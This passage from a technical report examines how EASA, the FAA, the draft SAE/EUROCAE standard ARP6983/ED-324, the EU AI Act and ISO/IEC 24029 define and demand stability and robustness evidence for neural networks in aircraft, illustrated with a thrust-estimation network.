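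Engineers also write tolerances as percentages. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describes an Airbus research prototype that predicts 81 structural stresses from 216 loads. In its stability property, inputs may vary by up to 5% of their value, and each output must stay between its own lower and upper bounds. A percentage would be a poor choice for the thrust network because it would allow no altitude error at sea level and no temperature error at 0 °C. The temperature tolerance would also depend on the unit, since 5% of 15 °C is less than one degree, but 5% of the same temperature in kelvins (288 K) is more than 14 degrees.

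However, separate lower and upper bounds are useful here. An estimate that is too high could lead a crew to expect a climb the aircraft cannot achieve, while one that is too low mostly reduces efficiency. An applicant could therefore allow larger underestimates than overestimates.

Engineers can measure δ instead of fixing it in advance. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* describes local robustness as the smallest change to an input that alters the network's prediction, and notes that formal verification tools can find this value. For the thrust network, a tool could look for the smallest multiple of the sensor tolerances at which the estimate moves by more than 500 N. Near a given flight condition, results of 1.8 and 1.02 would both pass, but only 1.8 would show a comfortable margin.

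### Monotonicity and output bounds

Engineers often specify properties that no objective mentions by name. Monotonicity means that an output only ever moves in one direction as a given input increases. For a network that predicts the remaining life of a bearing, more wear should never lengthen the prediction. For the thrust network, warmer air at the same speed and altitude should never raise the estimate:

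t′ ≥ t ⇒ f(v, h, t′) ≤ f(v, h, t)

A monotonicity requirement can catch errors that the stability limit allows. If the estimate rose by 100 N for each degree of warming, the network could still satisfy the 500 N limit while wrongly predicting better climb performance on hotter days. Monotonicity does not imply stability either, since a monotonic estimate could fall by 5,000 N in a single degree.

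An applicant should specify monotonicity only in the inputs for which the physics supports it. In some engines, thrust falls and then rises again as airspeed increases, so a network required to predict a steady fall would be wrong. Ducoffe therefore lists partial monotonicity, meaning monotonicity in only some inputs, among the requirements for surrogates.

An output bound requires the result to stay within a range, either throughout the ODD or under stated conditions. All these kinds of property appear in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a contest between verification tools that includes networks for predicting the remaining life of aircraft components. Its monotonicity properties shift inputs by 5% to 20% from a given point, and its "if-then" properties require the predicted life to be in an expected range when the inputs are in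 certain ranges.

The bound can also depend on the reference model. The braking-distance surrogate that Ducoffe described should overestimate the distance, because an underestimate might lead a crew to land on a runway that is too short. For thrust, the safe error is an underestimate.

Neither DA-02 nor LM-02 lists monotonicity, but an applicant can capture it as a functional requirement. The applicant then verifies that requirement for the trained model under LM-10 and for the inference model inside the constituent under IMP-11. The table suggests where each property could serve as evidence.

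| Property | Illustrative requirement for the thrust network | Objectives it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Sensor errors within tolerance change the estimate by at most 500 N | LM-12, IMP-09 |
| Monotonicity | Warmer air never raises the estimate | LM-10, IMP-11 |
| Output range | The estimate stays between 0 and 60,000 N | LM-10, IMP-11, and EXP-06 if a monitor enforces the range in service |
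| One-sided error | The estimate never exceeds the simulation's result by more than 200 N | LM-10, SU-02 |
| Agreement after conversion | The trained and inference models differ by at most 5 N | IMP-06 |

For the last row, the applicant sets the tolerance under IMP-01, the objective for implementation requirements. The 5 N should count toward the 200 N that the team allowed for copying errors.

EASA and Collins Aerospace tested this approach in a 2023 project called ForMuLA, which applied formal methods to a network that estimates bearing life. They examined stability, robustness and "intended behaviour", and Cofer lists monotonicity among the properties the project verified.

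Unlike stability, monotonicity has no δ or ε in its formula for the applicant to set. But a trained network may satisfy the property almost everywhere and fail in a few places, so someone must still decide how much failure is acceptable. *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues, 2024) considers monotonicity of paramount safety interest for a network that estimates braking distance. Its method calculates lower and upper bounds on the volume of the input space where the property fails. An applicant could set a maximum for that volume, but failures might still be frequent, because even a small volume could contain the conditions of an ordinary landing.

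### Should everyone use the same limits?

The thrust example shows why a universal ε would work badly. If the aircraft weighed twice as much, the same gradient requirement would allow a thrust error of 2,000 N instead of 1,000 N. With the same simulation and copying errors, ε would rise from 500 N to 1,500 N. Using 500 N for both aircraft would require needless work for the heavier one, while using 1,500 N could let the lighter one miss its required accuracy. A universal limit would work even less well across different functions, since a limit in newtons cannot apply to a camera-based detector.

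Leaving the choice to applicants also fits conventional practice, in which a component's required accuracy depends on the system it belongs to. And it avoids fixing numbers before anyone has much experience with them.

The drawback is that the applicant chooses the standard by which the authority will judge the applicant's product. Squaring the errors before adding them, covering 95% of sensor errors and using the rounder measure of distance are each defensible in some settings. An applicant who made all three choices would specify a much weaker property than one who made none of them, yet both could report that their network was stable. Because development is iterative, an applicant might also loosen a limit after seeing a network fail it. Passing changes to the safety assessment offers some protection if the safety engineers understand what a different measure of distance leaves out.

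Published work does not yet offer a benchmark. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the input perturbation for the remaining-life networks varies from 5% to 40%. This range is useful for comparing tools, but it does not show how much noise an aircraft's sensors produce. Teams can differ even on the operational design domain (ODD). Werner applied the tabular method to a collision-avoidance system and obtained a more detailed ODD than others had defined for the same use case.

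A compromise would be to standardise the method and the sensor errors while leaving ε to each project. Many aircraft use similar airspeed and temperature sensors, so applicants have little reason to invent their own δ, whereas ε depends on the aircraft and on what the system does with the output. EASA already expects industry standards to define ODD parameters. Such a standard could also give typical errors for each parameter, the share of errors to cover and how to combine those errors. EASA still describes the evidence in general terms. Its 2026 paper for a meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) includes robustness testing in the evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain.

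## What does the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard ask for?

The draft joint standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, could settle many of the details that EASA leaves to applicants. SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 began working together in 2019 and have not yet published it. EUROCAE's web page *WG-114* gives ED-324 a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

The draft is not freely available either. When the committee released Draft 7 for comment in August 2025, non-members had to register with EUROCAE to read it, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) set a mid-September deadline. The public knows of the draft's contents mainly through the committee's slides and papers by engineers who follow the work. Any of the contents may change before publication.

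The publication date has moved repeatedly. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a first public version. By the middle of 2025, EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE told the FAA they were aiming for June 2026. They were then working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot, which had closed in April, and planned a second ballot for March 2026. Each delay has been about six months, so the December 2026 date may slip too.

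The title has also changed. In its 2025 consultation, EUROCAE called the document a "process standard" for products "implementing AI". The current title refers to "development and assurance considerations" for systems that use machine learning, which is closer to what the first issue covers.

### What the first issue covers

The first issue covers only supervised models that engineers train before service and that do not change in operation. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic management. A second issue will add other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

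The applicant still starts with a conventional safety assessment. If the required level is stricter than airborne level C, the applicant cannot use the standard. The equivalent limits for air traffic systems are AL 3 and SWAL 2, on two scales for ground software.

For airborne equipment, this matches EASA's Issue 02 (March 2024), which also stops at level C. For ground systems the two differ, because EASA initially excludes AL 3 and SWAL 2. A company could develop a SWAL 2 warning tool for air traffic controllers as the committee recommends, and EASA would still not accept it.

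The standard's first issue also leaves out information security and human factors, both of which EASA covers in Issue 02. EUROCAE plans a separate report on each, targeted for 31 December 2026, but these reports will assess concerns and are not part of the standard. The omission of security affects robustness because Issue 02 treats adversarial inputs as both a security and a robustness topic. Public accounts of the draft do not make clear whether its robustness checks include inputs altered by an attacker.

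### Where engineers check each property

The standard uses the same W-shaped process as EASA's guidance and the same basic unit, the ML constituent. The committee allows a constituent to contain several software or hardware items, such as an image-processing program and a graphics processor that runs the network. A constituent can also be one part of a single item, such as a small network inside a larger flight-management program.

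As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the process, engineers write requirements, prepare data and train the model, much as in EASA's guidance. For the thrust network from the previous section, the requirements would include the 500-newton (N) stability limit.

ML validation checks whether the requirements are correct and complete, for example whether 500 N is the right limit. It has little to do with the validation set. ML verification checks whether the data sets, the descriptions of data processing and the trained model meet those requirements, for example whether the network stays within 500 N.

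*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre et al., 2025) places the verification of stability, generalisation, performance and robustness at the end of the first V, on the trained model. In slides on robustness during ARP6983 development, Ducoffe links this verification to showing the absence of unintended functionality. The wording of the standard's objectives is not public, so it is unclear whether the committee, like EASA under LM-12, expects stability evidence to cover the whole ODD.

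The second V covers implementation. Engineers develop the software under DO-178C and any custom electronics under DO-254, the equivalent standard for hardware. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a chip design for running neural networks, describes this reuse of established standards as a primary purpose of the joint standard.

Before the conventional work begins, engineers must ensure that the implementation will preserve the trained model's performance. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers cannot verify this item by item and have to assess it in the integrated system or software. For example, if a network is split in half across two processors, neither half produces an estimate to compare with the trained model's.

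### Carrying the results over to the aircraft

The draft connects the two Vs with a document called the ML Model Description. This document records the model's operations, the order in which data flow between them, and the final weights, but omits training details such as the learning rate. Programmers can work from a complete specification without needing the software that trained the model.

Valot and colleagues read the draft as setting two objectives for this step. The description must unambiguously define every operation and the rules for combining operations, and the inference model must preserve the described behaviour. On their reading, engineers who meet both objectives do not have to repeat the checks from the first V. This would take less work than EASA's IMP-09 and IMP-10, under which applicants verify the stability and robustness of the inference model itself.

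An unambiguous description is hard to write. A formula may not specify what happens when an 8-bit integer at its maximum of 127 increases by one. The order of additions can also change the result, because rounding can make (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c), and two processors may round differently. Valot and colleagues use ONNX, a common file format for exchanging models, and find that it leaves out critical details of some operations and does not define what happens when a number exceeds the range of its data type.

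An applicant could avoid these differences by making the inference model match the trained model bit for bit, but this takes a lot of effort and ties the work to one version of the training software. Valot and colleagues propose leaving a margin instead. If the mean absolute error must be at most 0.07 and the trained model achieves 0.053, conversion can change each output by up to 0.017 without breaking the limit.

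They applied the method to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight. They calculated a margin for each of eight accuracy measures, and the tightest was 0.008. The converted network ran on an embedded processor with 32-bit numbers, and its output differed from the original's by at most 0.0000007 across 4,288 test samples. A version with 12-bit integers differed by up to 0.02 and failed.

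However, the 0.008 margin is too generous. Valot and colleagues calculate it from the trained model's average signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. Conversion errors need not cancel in the same way, and using the mean absolute error instead gives a margin of about 0.003. The 32-bit network still passes easily, but a version with 16-bit floating-point numbers, which differed by up to 0.003, becomes borderline.

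None of the eight measures concerns stability, but a similar calculation works for it. If conversion changes every output by at most e, and the trained model satisfies the stability formula with output bound ε, then the inference model satisfies it with bound ε + 2e. The e is doubled because conversion can shift the two outputs in opposite directions. In the thrust example, the trained and inference models may differ by up to 5 N, so the trained model should meet a limit of 490 N for the inference model to stay within 500 N.

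This argument requires e to hold for every input in the ODD, and comparing the models on test samples does not prove that it does. Engineers can compare them on far more inputs than the test set contains, because they don't need to know the correct answers. Valot and colleagues suggest that future work could prove the bound. They also question whether the test set alone, which EASA specifies under IMP-08, is enough to check an implementation.

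### What "stability" means in the draft

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) notes that the draft uses "stability" for what researchers call local robustness. The paper's classifier detects faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn the satellite. It is locally robust at a given input if a specified disturbance to that input, such as a small amount of sensor noise, never changes its answer.

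Unlike EASA's stability formula, this refers to an unchanged class and so needs no output bound ε, which suits a classifier but not a thrust estimate. It also concerns the neighbourhood of a particular input, while LM-12 covers the whole ODD. Requiring an unchanged class around every possible input would raise the same problem as the example of the aircraft that fades into an empty sky.

The evidence for the draft's usage is a single footnote, but its source, Longuet, is well placed, working for the same company (Thales) as WG-114 co-chair Fateh Kaakai. Valot and colleagues also list stability and robustness as separate properties, which suggests that the committee, like EASA, reserves "robustness" for something other than small disturbances. An applicant should still check the published definitions before assuming that evidence for one text satisfies the other.

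SAE International issued the committee's taxonomy in December 2024 as AIR6987 (EUROCAE ER-027). The 25-page document classifies AI techniques. SAE states that it is not intended to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations, so it does not resolve the question.

The draft also addresses formal methods, which committee members discussed in EUROCAE's video series *AI in Aviation* (2025). In an episode released the following month, speakers from EASA, Airbus and the engineering company KBR discussed how the draft's contents trace to EASA's concept paper. The committee had intended some alignment with EASA from early on. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) told a safety mailing list that the document aimed "to some extent" to match EASA's objectives and its suggested means of compliance.

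### The FAA's objection

The FAA takes part in the committee's work, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report its concern that the standard emphasises how developers build a model over how well the deployed model performs. In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each one and show that the deployed system meets them.

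The table applies the six characteristics to the thrust network. The requirements are illustrative, and the matches with EASA's objectives are approximate.

| Characteristic | What it describes | Possible requirement | Related objectives in Issue 02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Every estimate is within 200 N of the simulation | LM-10 |
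| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | The system rejects estimates when airspeed exceeds 300 knots | LM-13, EXP-05 |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of error in prediction | The average error on new flight conditions is below 80 N | LM-04, LM-14 |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | The 80 N limit holds with 95% confidence | LM-04, LM-14 |
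| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes | One degree of temperature changes the estimate by at most 210 N | LM-12, IMP-09 |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs by the modelling data | The simulations span the full range of speed, altitude and temperature | DA-04, DM-07, DM-08 |

Sensitivity is a measured quantity closely related to stability, which is a condition that a model meets or fails. Suppose the applicant limits sensitivity throughout the ODD to 20 N per knot, 0.9 N per foot and 210 N per degree. The sensor errors allowed in the previous section could then change the estimate by at most 360 N, so the model would meet the 500 N stability requirement. Limiting only the average sensitivity would not guarantee this, because the estimate could still change sharply in a few places. The FAA's definition, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report it, does not specify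 whether to use the maximum or the average.

The definition of behaviour is unusual because, taken literally, it counts any output inside the ODD as intended, including a thrust estimate that is wrong by half. The applicant would have to catch such an error through the requirements on precision and expected error.

The FAA's concern is reasonable, because a team can follow every step of a process and still produce a poor network. Measuring the finished model shows how much its estimate changes when a sensor is slightly wrong, which records of careful data collection do not show.

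The committee argued for a process standard at an FAA meeting in August 2025. Its slides describe the standard as one of several safeguards. The safety assessment keeps machine learning out of the most critical functions, and the first issue covers only models trained in advance, which avoids the risks of learning in service. The severity of a failure determines which development objectives apply, and system-level requirements guide performance and data quality.

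The committee also describes its approach as performance-based, because it considers safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This approach addresses the FAA's concern only if the thresholds cover stability as well as average error.

A stronger argument for process evidence is that inspectors need it to interpret measurements of a finished model. A detector's measured error rate means little if developers used the test images to choose the model. An inspector can't tell whether that happened by examining the detector, so they need records of where the images came from and how the team used them.

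The two approaches are therefore compatible in principle. An applicant could write the FAA's six characteristics into the constituent's requirements, follow the joint standard during development and measure all six on the finished system. Deciding how much verification to repeat on the deployed model is harder. If the final standard lets applicants carry results over from the trained model, as Valot and colleagues expect, the FAA may still ask for direct measurements.

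### EASA's conditions

EASA's main worry is timing. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it wants the standard in time to support its rulemaking on AI, and they were then expecting publication in mid-2026. EASA also set three conditions for recognising the standard:

- It must continue to apply to both aircraft products and air traffic management.
- It must continue to cover ML constituents and models from end to end.
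- Its content must reflect a wide range of industry practice, based on multiple use cases and on experience from research and certification projects.

The scope that the committee presented in August 2025 appears to meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to judge because the worked examples are late. The committee planned to publish its use-case report, AIR6994, in the second quarter of 2026, around the same time as the standard. EUROCAE is now targeting 30 June 2027 for its use-case report and a separate volume of supporting information. If that date and the standard's target date both hold, applicants will have the standard for six months before they have official examples of how to apply it.

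## What legal force do these robustness demands have?

No EU or US aviation regulation yet sets a specific robustness requirement for neural networks. EASA's objectives come from a concept paper, which is not binding, and the joint standard is still a draft. However, an applicant may already have to meet LM-12 or LM-13, because EASA can write the concept paper's objectives into the terms of an individual project. EASA is also preparing general rules and published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025.

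### How binding each kind of text is

The Basic Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, is the foundation of European aviation safety law. Under it, the European Commission adopts more detailed regulations, such as Regulation (EU) No 748/2012 on initial airworthiness. EASA drafts these regulations but cannot adopt them. It can issue detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material on its own authority, all often called soft law.

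A text's legal rank determines how far an applicant can disagree with it. The table shows what would happen if LM-12's central demand, evidence of stability over the whole ODD, appeared in each kind of text.

| Text | Who issues it | Effect on the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | European Commission | Every applicant within its scope must comply |
| Detailed specification | EASA | The applicant must comply once EASA makes it part of the project's requirements, or show equivalent safety |
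| Acceptable means of compliance | EASA | The applicant may propose another way to meet the underlying requirement |
| Guidance material | EASA | It helps the applicant to interpret a requirement but adds none |
| Concept paper | EASA | No effect until EASA applies it to a project |
| Industry standard | SAE International, EUROCAE | No effect until an authority recognises it, usually as a means of compliance |

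Suppose a team can verify its detector in clear air but not in every combination of haze, sun and vibration. If coverage of the whole ODD were a detailed specification, the team would have to narrow the ODD or persuade EASA that the system is equally safe without full coverage. If it were only a means of compliance, the team could offer other evidence, such as evidence that a monitor rejects images from the unverified conditions.

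### Certification Review Items

EASA applies the concept paper to real projects through Certification Review Items (CRIs). In a CRI, EASA and the applicant record a question that the existing specifications do not settle, each side's position and the agreed answer. If a design is so new that the specifications are inadequate, EASA can also impose a special condition, a requirement written for that product. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA bases CRIs and special conditions on the concept paper's objectives and anticipated means of compliance. It has already done so for applications from several manufacturers and equipment suppliers.

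For the thrust network described earlier, EASA might open a CRI that lists LM-12 and IMP-09. The applicant might propose to prove that the 500-newton limit holds for all sensor errors within tolerance, and EASA might also ask for tests on the aircraft's computer. Once they agree, the applicant has to deliver the agreed evidence to obtain approval. The agreement would not bind a competitor with a similar network, who could negotiate a different limit.

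This arrangement lets EASA gain experience before it fixes a general rule. But CRIs usually stay between EASA and the applicant, so other companies cannot see which input bounds EASA accepted or how it judged coverage of the ODD. Because EASA leaves the limits to applicants, any consistent practice would develop through CRIs. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that authorities publish more detailed CRIs and issue papers for common uses of AI, so that everyone knows what to expect.

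### The FAA's issue papers

An FAA issue paper serves much the same purpose as a CRI, but Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "standards-first" and the American one "applications-first". EASA wrote a catalogue of objectives before approving any machine learning. The FAA encourages applicants to propose functions under the existing rules, and it uses new methods only where the existing ones are clearly inadequate. It settles novel questions project by project, following its Advisory Circular 20-166A. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, it favours starting with functions whose failure would do little harm.

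The issue paper for the Collins Aerospace cruise-altitude function applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment, so one negotiated agreement can support more than one approval. The network received no relief from the requirements for being a small part of a larger software system, and EASA takes the same position.

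The two routes could lead to different evidence on robustness. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the test results in the Collins submission covered accuracy, reliability and the criteria for the advisory function, but they do not mention a separate demonstration of stability. LM-12 would call for one in an EASA project based on Issue 02 (March 2024), even at level D. The FAA has since told industry that it expects requirements on a model's sensitivity, so a later applicant may face a similar demand in the United States.

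A company that sells the same equipment in the EU and the US may have to do the certification work twice. Under an existing agreement, each side can accept the other's certification findings. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest using this agreement for AI, with special conditions and issue papers that both authorities accept.

Elsewhere, aviation authorities decide how much weight to give EASA's objectives. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) offered its approach as a reference point rather than a model to copy unchanged. It suggested questions for authorities to ask applicants, including how they verified robustness and whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

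### What EASA proposed in NPA 2025-07

EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. According to its full title, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), it contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material on "artificial intelligence trustworthiness". The specifications are known as DS.AI. If EASA adopts the proposal, its expectations for AI will move up from a concept paper into all three kinds of soft law.

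The proposal concerns systems that assist people or work with them, which EASA calls Level 1 and Level 2 AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) says the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking task, bases the work on Issue 02, so the objectives on stability and robustness are the starting point for DS.AI. Each objective could naturally become a detailed specification, and its anticipated means of compliance could become an acceptable means of compliance. LM-12 would then require stability throughout the ODD, and tests with sensor noise would be one recognised way to show it.

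The ethics objectives suggest that EASA did not convert everything so directly. In the slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, EASA representative Waller invites comments on the proposal and outlines EASA's plans for these objectives. EASA planned to keep several unchanged, but to move overreliance on AI to human factors and the user's interaction with AI to explainability. Waller also links the ethics objectives to articles of the EU AI Act on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. He gives no corresponding plan for robustness.

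EASA described the assurance requirements in more detail in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the proposal for the aviation training industry. Organisations would have to:

- define the operational domain and show that the training, validation and test data represent it
- keep those data sets independent of one another
- verify the system's performance and robustness
- define measurable performance indicators, monitor the system in service and detect deviations from what they expected.

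EASA also told Halldale that the proposal addresses behaviour on data from outside the intended domain, which matches the out-of-distribution tests of LM-13. EASA discussed robustness as one topic and did not mention model stability or formal methods separately. For an applicant who plans to rely on proofs, the most important details of DS.AI are therefore whether stability keeps its own provision, whether the evidence must still cover the whole ODD, and whether EASA placed that coverage in a specification or in a means of compliance.

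Two of the proposal's restrictions also affect robustness. EASA would initially limit how critical a function can be, as it did in Issue 02. It would also prohibit a certified system from learning in operation, so developers would have to train a new version offline and introduce it through a controlled change. This keeps stability evidence usable, because a proof about one set of weights does not cover another.

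The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter conditions. It told Halldale that AI must meet the same standards as other aviation systems, and that "black box" systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Taken literally, this would exclude most large neural networks, even robust ones. A proof that sensor noise cannot change a thrust estimate by more than 500 newtons does not explain how the network produced the estimate. EASA instead relies on giving operators enough explanation to understand the system's limits and step in when necessary.

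### Why DS.AI needs a second proposal

DS.AI is a general framework, and adopting it would not by itself oblige anyone to use it. An applicant for an aircraft approval follows Regulation 748/2012 and the specifications that apply under it, so the applicant has no general duty to comply with DS.AI until those rules refer to it. EASA could still cite DS.AI in a CRI, as it now cites the concept paper.

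EASA plans to make the connection in a second NPA. The terms of reference divide the task into four parts: the general framework, its means of compliance and guidance, changes for the aviation domains identified in the AI Act, and changes for other domains such as aerodromes. The list of texts to amend has 17 entries, including those on initial airworthiness, air traffic management, drones, pilot licensing and ground handling.

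The second proposal could change the practical effect of the robustness demands without changing their wording. For example, EASA could apply DS.AI to any airborne function that uses machine learning, or only to functions above a certain level of criticality. In its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA said the assurance effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the system.

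### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and covers AI across the economy. Its requirements for high-risk systems are in Chapter III, Section 2. On its page for NPA 2025-07, EASA presents the proposed specifications as a response to that section.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy and robustness against which developers tested the system, and any known circumstances that could affect those levels. Neither article specifies how to measure robustness, and Article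 15 contains nothing like EASA's formula with an input bound δ and an output bound ε.

Article 15 also uses the word "robustness" more broadly than LM-12 and LM-13. It allows developers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup plans. Switching to an older calculation whenever a network fails therefore counts toward robustness, although it does not make the network's own output more stable. Article 15 treats adversarial inputs and poisoned training data as cybersecurity problems, whereas EASA places adversarial inputs under both security and robustness.

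An aircraft detector does not have to comply with Article 15 directly. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation so that the Commission must take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 "into account" when it adopts certain rules on AI safety components in airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. The requirements therefore affect applicants only through the resulting aviation rules.

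The phrase "into account" leaves EASA and the Commission considerable freedom. They could keep whole-ODD stability, which goes beyond Article 15, or adopt something looser, as long as they have considered it. The phrase also limits the role of general European standards. AESIA's *Robustness guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisory agency, identifies prEN 18229-2 as the future foundational standard for assessing accuracy and robustness under the AI Act, but a drone maker who followed that standard would still have to satisfy the aviation rules.

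### Progress by late 2026

AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA had opened NPA 2025-07 for a three-month consultation. Comments eventually closed in March 2026. On 10 September, according to Ryan, EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to the comments. EASA had planned the second NPA for 2026 but had not published it by that date. DS.AI was therefore still a proposal, and its final wording was not confirmed.

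Meanwhile, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and logic) and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. DS.AI covers a narrower set of systems because EASA based it on Issue 02.

The AI Act's timetable has also changed. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, in late June. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

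These dates do not set a deadline for aviation applicants, whose obligations depend on when the Commission and EASA adopt aviation rules. The delay may still ease the pressure on EASA, which wants the joint standard ready in time to support its rulemaking. EASA did not mention the Omnibus or a revised schedule in its September paper.

It is also unclear whether EASA has approved its first machine-learning application. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. EASA's September 2026 paper lists concept papers, rulemaking and research among the agency's recent activities, but no approval. This omission is weak evidence that none exists, because an approval could have received little publicity, particularly if it was for a minor piece of equipment.

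Any early approvals will probably be for Level 1 systems, which assist a person. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect a Level 2 system to be approved before 2035. If that is right, the Level 2 provisions of DS.AI could be in place for years before an applicant completes a project under them.

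## How well does the aviation guidance match the ISO/IEC robustness standards?

A company that supplies neural networks to several industries may already assess their robustness under the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which the subcommittee SC 42 writes for all industries. EASA and SC 42 don't always mean the same thing by terms such as "robustness" and "stability", so an applicant who wants to reuse an ISO/IEC assessment in an aviation project has to work out which EASA objective each result supports.

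### The three parts of the series

Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that gives an overview of ways to assess robustness and sets no requirements.

Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full international standard on the use of formal methods. It covers four properties: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. The committee does not consider this list complete. Each has a matching criterion, a test of whether the property holds in a stated domain.

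Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) covers statistical methods. On 8 December 2025 it was a Draft International Standard, open for comment and subject to change.

In all ISO/IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so the verb determines what an assessor can insist on.

### Stability, in closed and open form

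Part 2 of the ISO/IEC standards describes stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. A stability criterion has to hold throughout a domain, not only on the images in a test set. It "shall" state at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property.

Engineers can ask about stability in two ways. The closed form is a yes-or-no question about whether the variation is under a given threshold. For the thrust network described earlier, engineers might ask whether sensor errors within tolerance change the estimate by at most 500 newtons (N). In the open form, they ask for the size of the largest stable domain, as when they measure δ instead of fixing it in advance, as described earlier.

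The toy network in the first section shows the difference. Near x = 2, its output rises as fast as its input, so the input can move by 0.2 either way before the output changes by more than 0.2. Near x = 0.5, the output rises three times as fast, so the input can move by only about 0.067. With sensor noise of 0.1, the closed form gives "yes" at 2 and "no" at 0.5. The open form shows that the noise would have to fall by about a third for the network to pass at 0.5.

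With several inputs, "largest" needs a definition. Suppose the thrust estimate changes by 20 N per knot, 0.9 N per foot and 210 N per °C everywhere. If a team multiplies all three sensor tolerances by the same factor, it reaches the 500 N limit at a factor of about 1.39, with errors of 4.2 knots, 139 feet and 1.39 °C. If it instead looks for the three limits that enclose the greatest volume, it gets 8.3 knots, 185 feet and 0.79 °C. This second region is about 50% larger by volume, but it leaves out temperature errors between 0.79 and 1 °C, which the sensor specification allows.

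For a classifier, the criterion tests whether a decision holds for every input in the domain. For example, the aircraft detector might have to output "aircraft" for every image that differs from one photograph of an airliner by up to two grey levels per pixel. ISO/IEC considers the criterion well suited to domains where engineers know the right answers are similar. An applicant could therefore address the problem of the aircraft that fades into an empty sky by writing one criterion for images with a clearly visible aircraft and another for empty sky.

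EASA's stability formula (March 2024), which has an input bound δ and an output bound ε, differs slightly from the ISO/IEC criteria. A detector that always outputs "no aircraft" satisfies EASA's formula because its output never changes, but it fails an ISO/IEC criterion that requires the output "aircraft".

EASA's formula also compares every pair of nearby inputs, whereas an ISO/IEC criterion covers one domain as a whole. Between x = 2 and x = 4, the toy network's output rises from 4 to 6. The network therefore fails a criterion that allows a variation of 0.2 over that range, even though noise of 0.1 never changes its output by more than 0.1. To reproduce EASA's formula, an applicant would have to apply the criterion to the small neighbourhood around each input.

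The committee advises against using stability properties for chaotic systems, in which tiny changes rightly lead to large ones, except to compare networks. EASA makes no exception for chaotic systems under LM-12, its objective on the stability of the trained model.

### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is how much the output varies when the inputs change. For a network that estimates a number, engineers could use the same measurement to assess both stability and sensitivity. The committee recommends stability criteria for decisions, such as "aircraft" or "no aircraft", and considers sensitivity criteria especially suitable for numerical estimates. A sensitivity criterion "shall" state its domain and the thresholds to check. For example, the applicant might allow a 1 °C error to change the thrust estimate by at most 210 N anywhere in the ODD.

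EASA's formula with ε = 500 N therefore resembles an ISO/IEC sensitivity criterion at least as closely as a stability criterion. An applicant could call the result "stability" in an EASA project and "sensitivity" in an ISO/IEC report and be consistent with both texts. "Sensitivity" would also fit the FAA's use of the term for the change in a model's output.

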